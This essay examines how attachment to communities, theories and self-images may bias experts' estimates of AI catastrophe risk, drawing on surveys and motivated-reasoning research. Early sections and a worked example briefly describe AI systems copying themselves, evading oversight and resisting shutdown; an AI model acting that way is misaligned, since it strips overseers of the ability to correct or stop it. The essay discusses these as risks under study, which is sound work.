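# How identity and group membership shape beliefs about AI risk

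## The dispute over AI risk and the attachments that may bias it

Advanced artificial intelligence might one day cause human extinction or another permanent disaster, such as humanity losing control of its future. People usually call this danger AI risk, though they also use the term for smaller harms. The sharpest dispute is about the permanent kind, and experts disagree enormously about how large that risk is. Some think catastrophe is close to certain if development continues, others think it hardly deserves attention, and many people at both ends have read the same arguments. Part of the disagreement may come from experts' attachments to a research community, to a theory they have spent years on, or to a picture of themselves as sober or brave.

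Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two routes to catastrophe that experts worry about. People could use a very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to create a biological agent. They could also lose control of an AI with aims its makers never intended, if it copies itself, evades oversight and resists shutdown. Loss of control seems more likely to people who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design ever better AIs until humans can no longer follow what is happening. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that once people had built a machine far cleverer than themselves, they would never have to invent anything else. In 1983, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that such machines would change the world far beyond human understanding.

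Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, retells this history to cast doubt on it. Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that AI has proved important theorems. But existing systems improve only parts of themselves, under human direction and towards goals that humans supply, and Klainerman sees a wide gap between that and a process that sustains itself. Chemists, by comparison, have made many components of a cell but still cannot assemble a living one. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Klainerman relies on what nobody has yet demonstrated, while the employees rely on where they think progress is heading, and bias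 could affect how much weight a person gives to each.

Many experts express their view of AI risk as a p(doom), a personal probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The number means little without an event and a date, and both vary. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Harford (2026) quotes and questions this remark in *The problem with P(doom)*. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters, about a less severe event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. At one extreme, Scribner reports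 a p(doom) of 99.99%, with no date attached, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the other, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Some of this spread comes from differences in the events people are considering and the pace of AI progress they expect, rather than from bias. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), warned in September 2026 of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. People could lose control and survive, so this is a different event from Hubinger's. The panel's median estimate for 2100 differed by a factor of five between slow and rapid progress, so two forecasters who disagreed only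 about the pace of AI could still differ that much.

These differences probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because experts' answers vary widely even when they are asked the same question. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which later put the question to AI models, reports that the 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Different readings of "disempowerment" and different guesses about how fast AI will advance may explain some of that range. It is uncertain how much of the rest attachments explain.

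### The groups and their labels

Five groups do much of the arguing. They overlap, and none of them is unanimous.

Extinction is mostly not the main concern of academic machine-learning researchers, who study the algorithms behind modern AI. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in universities, industry and government what worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers that the survey suggests not. This is consistent with a median estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe, since a person can take that chance seriously and still worry more about something nearer.

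The AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ many of the people who warn about the technology, and often the same people build it. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied the common suspicion that such warnings are marketing in a thread that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If Coxon is right, people at these companies give lower estimates of the risk in public than they do in private.

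The rationalist and effective altruist communities took up AI risk before most universities did. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many concluded that they should go toward preventing an AI catastrophe. A good share of the people in AI safety came to the field through one or both communities.

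AI ethics researchers study harms that existing systems already do, such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Harford, an economist and columnist, similarly complains that the fuss about AI draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and expect delay to do more harm than speed.

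People's estimates of AI risk tend to match those of their group, but this link is little evidence of which came first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% from an audience at Harvard University before the event began, compared with 5% from researchers on a nearly identical question. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. People who already worry about AI go to events about AI risk, just as they join organisations that work on it.

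The labels used in this debate have different origins, and some people reject the ones given to them. In the 2000s, members of online forums about the exhaustion of oil used "doomer" for people who expected society to collapse. Critics later applied the word to people worried about AI, many of whom resent it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and said in 2025 that being called a doomer made him very angry. "Accelerationism" began as a critic's word for a strand of political thought, used by the theorist Benjamin Noys around 2010. In 2022 a group of technologists on Twitter, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon under a pseudonym, proudly adopted it as "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism. People called "optimists" mostly chose the label themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist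 Manifesto" in 2023, and the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope called themselves AI optimists that year because they expected AI to be easy to control.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats "doomer" and "accelerationist" as name-calling and as a sign that the online debate has begun to turn tribal. The labels are also a poor guide to how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Amodei's range is well above the median researcher's, yet he runs a company that builds AI and rejects the label "doomer". Plainer terms are "concerned" for people who give a high probability of catastrophe and "sceptical" for people who give a low one.

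### Bias, motive and identity

Suppose a researcher dislikes a paper reporting that a new training method makes AI systems much safer. The researcher could have several reasons, and they don't all involve the same fault.

When a paper contradicts a dozen earlier experiments, some doubt is reasonable, because a surprising result that conflicts with good evidence is often wrong. Doubt becomes *confirmation bias* when the researcher goes beyond what the earlier evidence supports, for example by hunting for flaws they would have missed in a more welcome paper, or by forgetting this one within a month. Confirmation bias means favouring what one already believes when choosing, weighing or recalling evidence. It can happen without a motive, simply because people think first of what is already on their minds.

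Or the researcher may doubt the paper because it threatens a grant that depends on the problem remaining unsolved. This is *motivated reasoning*, the unconscious bending of reasoning towards conclusions that are comfortable or useful to hold. A researcher with no earlier opinion about the method could still fall into it. Someone who sees that the paper is right but attacks it to save the grant is being dishonest, which calls for different remedies.

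Or the researcher's colleagues may think the method is foolish and would disapprove of anyone who praised it. Bending one's judgement to avoid their disapproval is *identity-protective reasoning*, which is motivated reasoning aimed at protecting one's standing in a group or one's self-image. A researcher who takes pride in not being fooled by safety claims may react the same way even when alone.

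When an expert gives a paper a low mark, an observer can't tell whether the cause is the expert's earlier evidence, funding or colleagues. Separating these would require changing one and holding the others fixed, for example by guaranteeing the expert's grant while keeping the evidence and colleagues the same. Psychologists can arrange something like this in a laboratory, but it rarely happens by itself among AI experts, because a person's earlier evidence, funding and friends tend to favour the same view. So when concerned researchers rate worrying papers highly, or sceptical ones rate reassuring papers highly, the pattern alone doesn't show whether a motive influenced the ratings.

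### Three attachments

In a 2026 review, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who earlier studied the brain mechanisms behind cognitive biases, asked the AI risk community to consider whether motivated reasoning affects its beliefs, and attempted a rough calculation of the size of the effect. Herd thought motivated reasoning could push in several directions. It might come from a wish for a bright future, or from attachment to theories, groups, or "identities as farsighted or willing to look doom in the face". Herd did not exempt anyone, and admitted to not having corrected all of these biases personally.

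One such attachment is to a community. People rely on colleagues and friends for jobs, invitations and respect, and they can lose these by holding an opinion that embarrasses the group. Which opinions are awkward to hold depends on the workplace, from a high estimate of the risk in a department where people treat extinction as science fiction to a low estimate in an office full of people who gave up other careers to prevent it.

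Another attachment is to a theory or a life's work. Someone who has spent fifteen years arguing that advanced AI will seek power, or that it will not, has a lot to lose by finding a flaw in that argument. It is easy to suspect people on both sides of this bias. Klainerman is a mathematician who argues that machines will not replace mathematicians, and Anthropic pays Hubinger to work on the danger Hubinger warns about. Either could be biased, but their jobs do not show that they are wrong.

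The last attachment is to a self-image. People like to think of themselves as sober, hopeful, quick to see what others miss, or able to face bad news, and each of these traits seems to fit a particular estimate of AI risk. People can keep a self-image when they change jobs or friends, so it could still bias someone who has left every group that once rewarded it.

Attachments to a community, a theory, and a self-image often occur together, but their effects on estimates of AI risk should differ. If attachment to a community biases estimates, they should shift when people move between groups. Bias from attachment to a theory should be strongest on questions the theory addresses, while bias from attachment to a self-image should persist across groups and questions.

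### Why errors can persist

In many professions, experience would gradually correct such biases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe when this happens in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent years documenting experts' errors and Klein admiring their skill, but they agreed that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment has stable regularities, the expert has had enough practice to learn them, and feedback is quick and clear. Chess players and firefighters work under these conditions, but even confident stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters do not.

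Forecasts of AI catastrophe do badly on every condition. The systems do not exist yet, so nobody has practised on them, and regularities in today's models may not hold for their successors. Feedback is the biggest problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting measurable by having people define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the event is the death of everyone.

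A decade without a catastrophe would do little to show which of the lower risk estimates was more accurate. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe in that decade at 1% and another puts it at 10%, they give a quiet decade chances of 99% and 90%. The ratio is 1.1, so a quiet decade would be almost no evidence for either forecaster. It would be stronger evidence against a forecaster who had said 90%, since the ratio would then be 99 to 10, or about ten to one. Quiet years can therefore discredit very high estimates with near deadlines, but they barely distinguish between lower estimates, which most of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave. A bias that turned 1% into 10%, or 10% into 1%, could go uncorrected for a whole career.

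Smaller disasters may offer some feedback sooner. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. But it isn't obvious what people would learn from such an event. A concerned researcher could see it as a sign that worse is coming. Some of the panel's forecasters instead expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster grew large enough to kill a tenth of humanity.

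## How a motive can change an estimate

Wanting AI to be safe can change an expert's estimate by influencing the many small choices behind it, such as which papers to read and when to stop reading. The expert can't simply decide to believe that AI is safe, and usually doesn't notice this influence. Herd explains the influence through reinforcement learning, in which the brain repeats whatever has brought reward. People usually find it rewarding to be right, but also to reach an answer that they or their friends like, and Herd thinks the brain combines these rewards when directing attention. A thought that could lead to an embarrassing change of mind feels slightly unpleasant, so the person's attention shifts before they have considered it.

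*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) gives a similar account from political science. People feel liking or dislike for a politician before they recall any facts about them, and the feeling affects how they handle what they read next. On this view, people try to be fair and often fail, rather than lying to themselves.

### Choosing a framing

Before weighing evidence, a person has to break the question into parts. Herd compares two researchers who did this differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe by 2070, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%. He later raised the estimate to 10%. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit that studies AI risk, listed things that must all go right for humanity to avoid disaster when human-level AI arrives, and put the chance of disaster above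 90%.

The layout alone can change the estimate a great deal. Someone without firm views might write 80% next to each of six items, which gives a product of 26%. That is the chance of catastrophe if the items are steps towards catastrophe, but if they are requirements for survival, it is the chance of survival, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. A perfectly consistent person would give different numbers in the two layouts, but someone who is unsure could easily give similar ones.

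None of this shows that Carlsmith or Soares had a motive, since each may have picked the layout that seemed to fit the problem. Herd could make the two layouts agree with deliberate effort, and found no experiment close enough to expert reasoning to estimate the size of the framing effect. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models how a motive could affect an estimate by distorting how informative a piece of news seems. Some people then adopt whichever explanation fits the news best, while others keep several explanations and adjust the weight they give each. A small distortion could switch someone who keeps only the best explanation from one view to the other, but it would only slightly shift someone who keeps both.

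Experimental evidence also suggests that changing what people focus on can change their beliefs without giving them much new information. *'Us versus Them'* (Schwerter, 2026) describes an online experiment with nearly 13,000 people in which the researchers drew attention to social conflicts. Participants' beliefs moved towards those of their own group, even on factual questions. People who were, say, economically progressive but culturally conservative responded differently depending on which conflict the researchers had brought up. If AI experts respond similarly, describing their dispute as a fight between doomers and accelerationists could make their estimates diverge.

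### Selecting evidence

Psychologists know much more about what people choose to read. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) pooled 300 results from experiments that mostly follow the same design. Participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles, typically half on their side and half against. In an early experiment from 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then overwhelmingly chose to hear the speech that agreed with them.

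Across the 300 results, the preference for agreeable material averaged 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.39. That converts to choosing about 1.9 agreeable articles for every disagreeable one. Albarracín said in a University of Illinois announcement that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

The preference was about twice as strong on issues connected to people's values (0.51) as on other issues (0.24), as you would expect if people were defending something. It was also stronger among people with little confidence in their view (0.45) than among the very confident (0.23), perhaps because less confident people doubted they could answer an opposing argument. It reversed (−0.39) when the opposing material was more useful for the task, for instance when participants expected to debate the issue. Only 11 of the 300 results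 come from such situations, but AI experts are often in them because they have to answer critics in public. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (Buder et al., 2023) found a similar reversal when people interacted online. However, people who read opposing arguments in order to rebut them may not consider them fairly.

The desire for comfort can also conflict with the desire to confirm one's opinion. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* reports that people facing a suggested threat to their health preferred reassuring information, possibly even when it contradicted what they already thought, though the researchers call this conclusion tentative. A researcher who is frightened of AI could therefore be drawn both to alarming papers that confirm their opinion and to reassuring ones that relieve their fear.

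### Judging evidence

Taber and Lodge ran two experiments on how people judge arguments they are given, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. Each student answered questions about gun control or affirmative action, rated four arguments for and four against on a scale from 0 to 100, and then answered the questions again. The researchers took the arguments from campaign groups and political parties and edited them to similar length and difficulty. They repeatedly told students to set their feelings aside, and the students expected to have to explain the controversy to others.

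Students who felt strongly, and those who knew the most about politics, still rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. In the second experiment, students also wrote down what they had thought while reading some of the arguments. According to Herd, the most committed and knowledgeable students spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to criticize them. So they finished a balanced set of arguments with more reasons for what they already believed, and Taber and Lodge found that their opinions became more extreme.

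Later researchers have found this hardening of opinion only in some conditions. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment in which researchers tailored counterarguments to each participant's concerns. Mild counterarguments made people less certain of deeply held views, whereas vitriolic ones made their views more extreme. People's tendency to give higher ratings to arguments they agree with is much more robust. Herd puts the usual difference at 8% to 16%, or roughly a 4 instead of a 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

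### Remembering evidence and deciding when to stop

The evidence for biased memory is weak. Frimer (2017) lists it among the basic processes behind confirmation bias, but results in the studies Herd looked at range from about 10% better memory for agreeable material to no difference, and sometimes show better memory for disagreeable material. Participants in these studies were also mostly prompted to recall arguments they had seen earlier. An expert thinking alone gets no prompts, so the arguments that come to mind unaided probably matter more, and psychologists have studied this less. Herd suspects that people sometimes remember the most irritating argument against them instead of the best one. If so, someone could remember opposing arguments well and still have a poor picture of the other side.

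A motive can also affect how long someone keeps looking for evidence. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, argue that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. People therefore accept a welcome claim on a little supporting evidence, but look for flaws in an unwelcome one.

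Researchers tested the idea with a logic puzzle. Each of four cards has a letter on its front and a number on its back, and people see only one face of each. They say which cards they need to turn over to check a rule, such as that vowels are always paired with even numbers. The right choices are the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule. Usually only about a fifth of people solve it, and people often overlook the odd number.

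In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then checked a supposed finding that everyone with volatile emotions dies early, or that everyone with steady emotions does. Among students whose own early death the rule implied, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the others. In the second experiment, 80 students checked stereotypes. Of those checking a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% succeeded, compared with 16% of everyone else. Students did no better than usual on flattering stereotypes about their own group, so familiarity with the stereotype doesn't explain the difference.

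The motive made these students better at finding evidence against the rule. People who are motivated to doubt a claim often find real flaws in it, and Dawson and colleagues point out that most people accept an unwelcome claim when the evidence for it is strong. But people's beliefs become skewed when they scrutinise only the claims they don't want to accept.

Stopping early can tilt someone's conclusions even if they judge every paper fairly. Suppose papers are equally likely to be reassuring or alarming, and a hopeful reader stops as soon as the reassuring ones are ahead, or after three papers at most. Half the time, the first paper is reassuring and the reader stops there. One time in eight, an alarming paper is followed by two reassuring ones. So the reader ends up reassured 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who always reads three. The reader's estimates needn't be biased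 on average, because the reassurance usually rests on a single paper, while sometimes all three papers are alarming. But the reader would have to keep track of how strong the evidence was, and Herd worries that people remember their conclusions much better than the reasoning behind them.

### Whether expertise protects

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued in the 2010s that skilled reasoners can be the most biased. He and his colleagues gave about 1,100 American adults a table of results that is easy to misread. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, because 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the non-users. Someone who looks only at the 223 could easily conclude that the cream works.

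In another version, the same kind of numbers described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Now people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan called this "motivated numeracy", meaning that people who are good with numbers check the arithmetic only when the obvious answer is unwelcome. Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* quotes Kahan as saying that motivated reasoning "is not a consequence of stupidity" and that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to it.

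The claim that skill makes the bias worse has not held up well. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale, with an analysis plan fixed in advance, and did not find good evidence for the claim. People still favoured answers that suited their politics, but the bias did not grow steadily with numeracy as Kahan's theory predicts. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs an unbiased calculation would have given. More analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased answer and showed little sign of greater political bias.

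Intelligence, reflection and education don't seem to remove the bias either. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that "myside bias", the tendency to handle evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own opinions, has very little relation to intelligence. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, more reflective people were better at telling true claims from false ones, but reflection had no robust link to how much people favoured their own side. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* reports partisan bias at every level of education, with the largest bias among people most confident that their own side was unbiased.

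So skill and reflection probably make people more accurate without making them much less partisan. Most of this research studied members of the public judging politics or news, and it is uncertain how well the findings apply to specialists judging their own field. Specialists know more ways to catch errors, but also to explain away unwelcome results. Quick feedback would soon expose bad explanations, but forecasts of AI catastrophe get almost no feedback.

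### Different beliefs can look like a motive

A student who rates an argument for gun control as weak may be protecting an opinion, or may already have good reasons to think the argument's premises are false. The political scientist Andrew Little proved that, under a natural model of motives, an observer can't tell these two explanations apart from how people respond to information.

The proof is easiest to follow using odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies the odds by its *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

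Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%, and both hear a report that a new model resisted shutdown in a test. One thinks the testers would be four times as likely to publish such a report if the danger were real than if it were not. The Bayes factor is therefore 4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds and raises the estimate to 50%. The other distrusts the testers and thinks they would have published something alarming either way, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. They now disagree by 30 percentage points, even though both reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the testers and neither had a motive to prefer either answer.

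A motive can act as one more multiplier in the same arithmetic. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) treats a motivated reasoner as someone who acts as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for what they want to believe. If a person's evidence supports 20%, but attachment to a gloomy theory doubles the odds, they will estimate 33%, then raise this to 67% after a report with a Bayes factor of 4. Someone with no motive whose earlier evidence supported 33% would give the same estimates before and after the report, and the two will continue to agree whatever they both hear next.

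Little published the proof in 2025 after circulating a version as *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. Every motivated reasoner in the model has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who starts with different priors and reacts to news in the same way. So comparing how two camps in the dispute over AI react to the same news can't show that either has a motive. The proof doesn't clear experts accused of bias either, because a reaction that is consistent with honest reasoning may still have come from a motive.

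Herd accepts the proof but hesitates to call everyone it covers fully rational. If two equally intelligent people disagree only because of the evidence and colleagues they happened to encounter first, each has some reason to doubt that their own early influences led them to the right view.

### Experiments that isolate a motive

An experimenter can avoid Little's objection by assigning the motive at random, so that prior knowledge is similar, on average, across the groups. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in two experiments with 1,411 American adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers gave people a sham personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The participants then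 judged claims such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

People accepted claims that flattered their own team more readily than claims that flattered the other, although the groups didn't differ in what they knew beforehand. The researchers measured people's willingness to accept claims separately from their ability to tell true claims from false ones, and found the effect in their willingness. Herd describes the effect as small, which is unsurprising because people had been on their teams for only a few minutes.

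Other researchers have varied how much people want to belong. In *Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information*, experimenters sorted people into arbitrary groups, and people trusted and believed members of their own group more. Participants whom the experimenters exposed to social exclusion became less willing to believe statements that members of the other group endorsed. Dawson and colleagues' first experiment also avoids Little's objection, because chance decided which students would face a rule that threatened them.

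Thaler devised a test for motives that people already have. Participants first answer a factual question with a number that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A message then tells them that the true answer is higher or lower, and they judge whether it came from a source that tells the truth or one that says the opposite. Since they consider "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the message gives them no information about the source. Yet they trusted messages more when the messages suited their politics, on topics that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

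Thaler's method also suggests that some motives bias beliefs more than others. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) applies it in reverse to find out which questions provoke motivated reasoning, and concludes that the prospect of good news is not enough. If this also holds for beliefs about AI, a general hope that the future goes well may bias experts less than loyalty to a side does.

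Another test varies the order in which people get information. Bayes factors multiply to the same product in any order, so an unmotivated reasoner should reach the same belief whichever piece comes first. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomly varied when people learned about partisan endorsements of real ballot propositions. If an early endorsement changes how people treat what they read afterwards, their final beliefs will depend on the order, which different starting beliefs can't explain.

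*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that analyse data, sets a stricter standard by asking for a step-by-step record of the analysis, so that researchers can see whether the analyst searched harder or switched methods when a result was unwelcome. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, says scholars mostly agree that experimenters have to manipulate motives, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

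Even a clean experimental result would show only that motives can bias beliefs, not how much they bias AI experts, because experimenters can't randomly assign people to spend years in a research community. Outside the laboratory, group membership and values also go together. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* notes that in two-party countries it is hard to tell whether people are defending their party or values that most of the party shares. It would be just as hard to tell loyalty to the AI safety community from a sincere belief in caution.

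### Herd's calculation

Herd nevertheless tried to estimate the total effect. Each stage of reasoning feeds the next, so a modest bias at every stage could compound into a large one. Herd writes each bias as a Bayes factor, as though it were a piece of evidence, and multiplies the factors. There are eight because Herd counts four stages twice, once for a person's own bias and once for bias they pick up from people they trust. The calculation leaves out both stopping early and information cascades, in which people count one another's opinions as fresh evidence.

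These are the factors for what Herd calls a "typical thinker":

| Stage | Own bias | Bias from trusted people | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing framings | 1.25 | 1.25 | Guesses |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | Hart and colleagues for own bias, a guess for the other |
| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Rating experiments for own bias, a looser estimate for the other |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Mixed results for own bias, a guess for the other |
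| Product | 2.93 | 3.08 | 9.01 in total |

Herd then cuts 9.01 to 6.6, because the biases won't all push in the same direction. Someone whose evidence supports 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, would end up at 6.6 to 1, or about 87%. With other inputs, the same 50% becomes 58% for a person who works very hard against bias, about 70% for one who is careful mainly about what they read, and about 98% for a motivated person in an echo chamber. Herd says the inputs are little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to substitute their own.

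Only two of the eight factors, 1.9 for selecting evidence and 1.12 for judging it, rest fairly directly on experiments. Alone, these multiply to 2.1, which would turn 50% into 68%. The two selection factors contribute most to the full calculation, multiplying to 3.8, while the other six multiply to about 2.4. But experts probably also differ most from students in selection, since people who have worked on AI risk for years have usually met the main arguments on both sides. Herd concedes this but suspects that experts still select which arguments to take seriously. Setting both selection factors to 1.1 lowers the total from 9.01 to about 2.9.

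A more basic problem is that the experiments don't measure Bayes factors. Hart and colleagues' figure describes how often people choose articles that support their view, but the effect on belief depends on what those articles say. Suppose someone reads four articles for their view and two against. If each article is independent evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.1, the surplus of two multiplies the odds by about 1.2. If each has a Bayes factor of 3, it multiplies them by 9. If the articles all repeat arguments the reader already knows, the surplus should hardly change the odds. Herd's 1.9 could therefore easily be too high or too low.

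Scoring an agreeable paper 12% higher also doesn't mean that one's odds move 12% further, and some of the difference may not reflect belief. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* notes that people sometimes endorse claims insincerely to cheer for their side, and that paying for accuracy has consistently shrunk partisan disagreement, though by amounts that vary a lot between studies. But Herd applies the 1.12 only once, and an expert judges many papers. If a bias of that size applied to each of twenty papers, it alone would compound to a factor of 9.6.

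The step from 9.01 to 6.6 is also cruder than it looks. Herd describes it as an adjustment for a correlation of 0.7 between the biases, but the arithmetic is 1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1), which removes 30% of the excess over 1. Making the same 30% cut to the logarithm of the total, which is the natural scale for things that multiply, gives 4.7. Neither version captures what happens when biases conflict, because an opposing bias *divides* the odds. If a researcher's own inclinations are alarmist but their trusted colleagues are all sceptics, then on Herd's inputs the researcher's own biases multiply the odds by 2.93 and the colleagues' biases divide them by 3.08, which leaves almost no net bias. In the opposite case, where friends recommend what someone would have read anyway, the calculation may count one bias twice.

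Herd's central claim, that biases compound when they point the same way, doesn't depend on any of these inputs. But the calculation doesn't show which way they point. Someone whose evidence supports 20% would end up at 62% if a factor of 6.6 multiplied the odds, and at 4% if it divided them. That gap covers most of the range in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. So if Herd's numbers were right, bias could produce most of that disagreement among people with the same evidence. With only the two factors that rest on experiments, the same person would end up at about 35% or 11%, still a threefold gap.

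## Belonging to a research community

Herd calculates that slightly more than half of the bias comes from people the reasoner trusts, but he mostly guessed at the inputs. Members of a community often agree about AI risk. It is much less clear how much of that agreement comes from a wish to fit in, because a group can come to share an opinion in several other ways.

### How members come to agree

If nearly everyone in a research group thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, they may have joined because they already thought so. In that case, the group would be nearly unanimous without having changed anyone's mind.

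Members of the community may instead have joined undecided, then heard arguments for catastrophe every week and arguments against it twice a year. A newcomer who judges each argument fairly can still reach the wrong conclusion by hearing mostly one side.

Members may also treat each other's views as evidence, which psychologists call *informational influence*. This is often sensible, since someone who knows little about computer chips should listen to a colleague who designs them. For some experts, what their peers believe is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their mind about the main dispute.

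Finally, people who disagree may lose friends, a job or a grant. *Normative influence* is moving towards others' views to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. It is the only one of these causes that involves a motive to agree, and so the only one that can produce identity-protective reasoning. It can also change what people say without changing what they believe, as in Coxon's account of AI executives who sound calmer in public than in private.

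The same causes could make a department of sceptics agree that extinction is science fiction, and outsiders would struggle to tell which causes were at work. If people's estimates rise after they join a group, prior agreement can't explain the rise, but new arguments, respect for colleagues' judgement and fear of disapproval all could. Comparing public statements with anonymous answers would reveal some of the pressure to conform, but not where it has already changed a person's private view. Comparing members in permanent posts with those whose contracts are about to expire might help more. Both groups hear the same arguments from the same colleagues, but only the second has much to lose from disapproval, though its members would probably also be younger.

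Informational influence misleads people when they lose track of where an opinion came from. Suppose several researchers start at even odds on some claim about AI risk. A has evidence with a Bayes factor of 2, and so says 67%. B and C have no evidence of their own, trust A, and also say 67%. D hears all three, treats their opinions as independent evidence, and multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 to get odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. But A's evidence is all the group has, and it supports only 67%. If E then makes the same mistake with all four, E multiplies D's 8 by the combined 8 from the other three and gets odds of 64 to 1, or 98%.

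This is an information cascade, and nobody in it had a motive. B and C were reasonable to trust A, and D's only error was not asking B and C for their reasons. Cascades can also make people too sceptical. If A's evidence had supported 33% instead, D would have ended up at 11%.

Normative influence can make a cascade worse. Suppose B has private evidence against the claim that is exactly as strong as A's evidence for it, so the group's combined evidence supports 50%. B doesn't want to argue with A, so B says 67% like everyone else. D still arrives at 89% and can't tell that one of the three witnesses withheld contrary evidence.

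### Academic AI researchers

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell accused fellow AI researchers of letting loyalty to their field affect their judgement. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks the risk from AI is serious. His main example was a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, which stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

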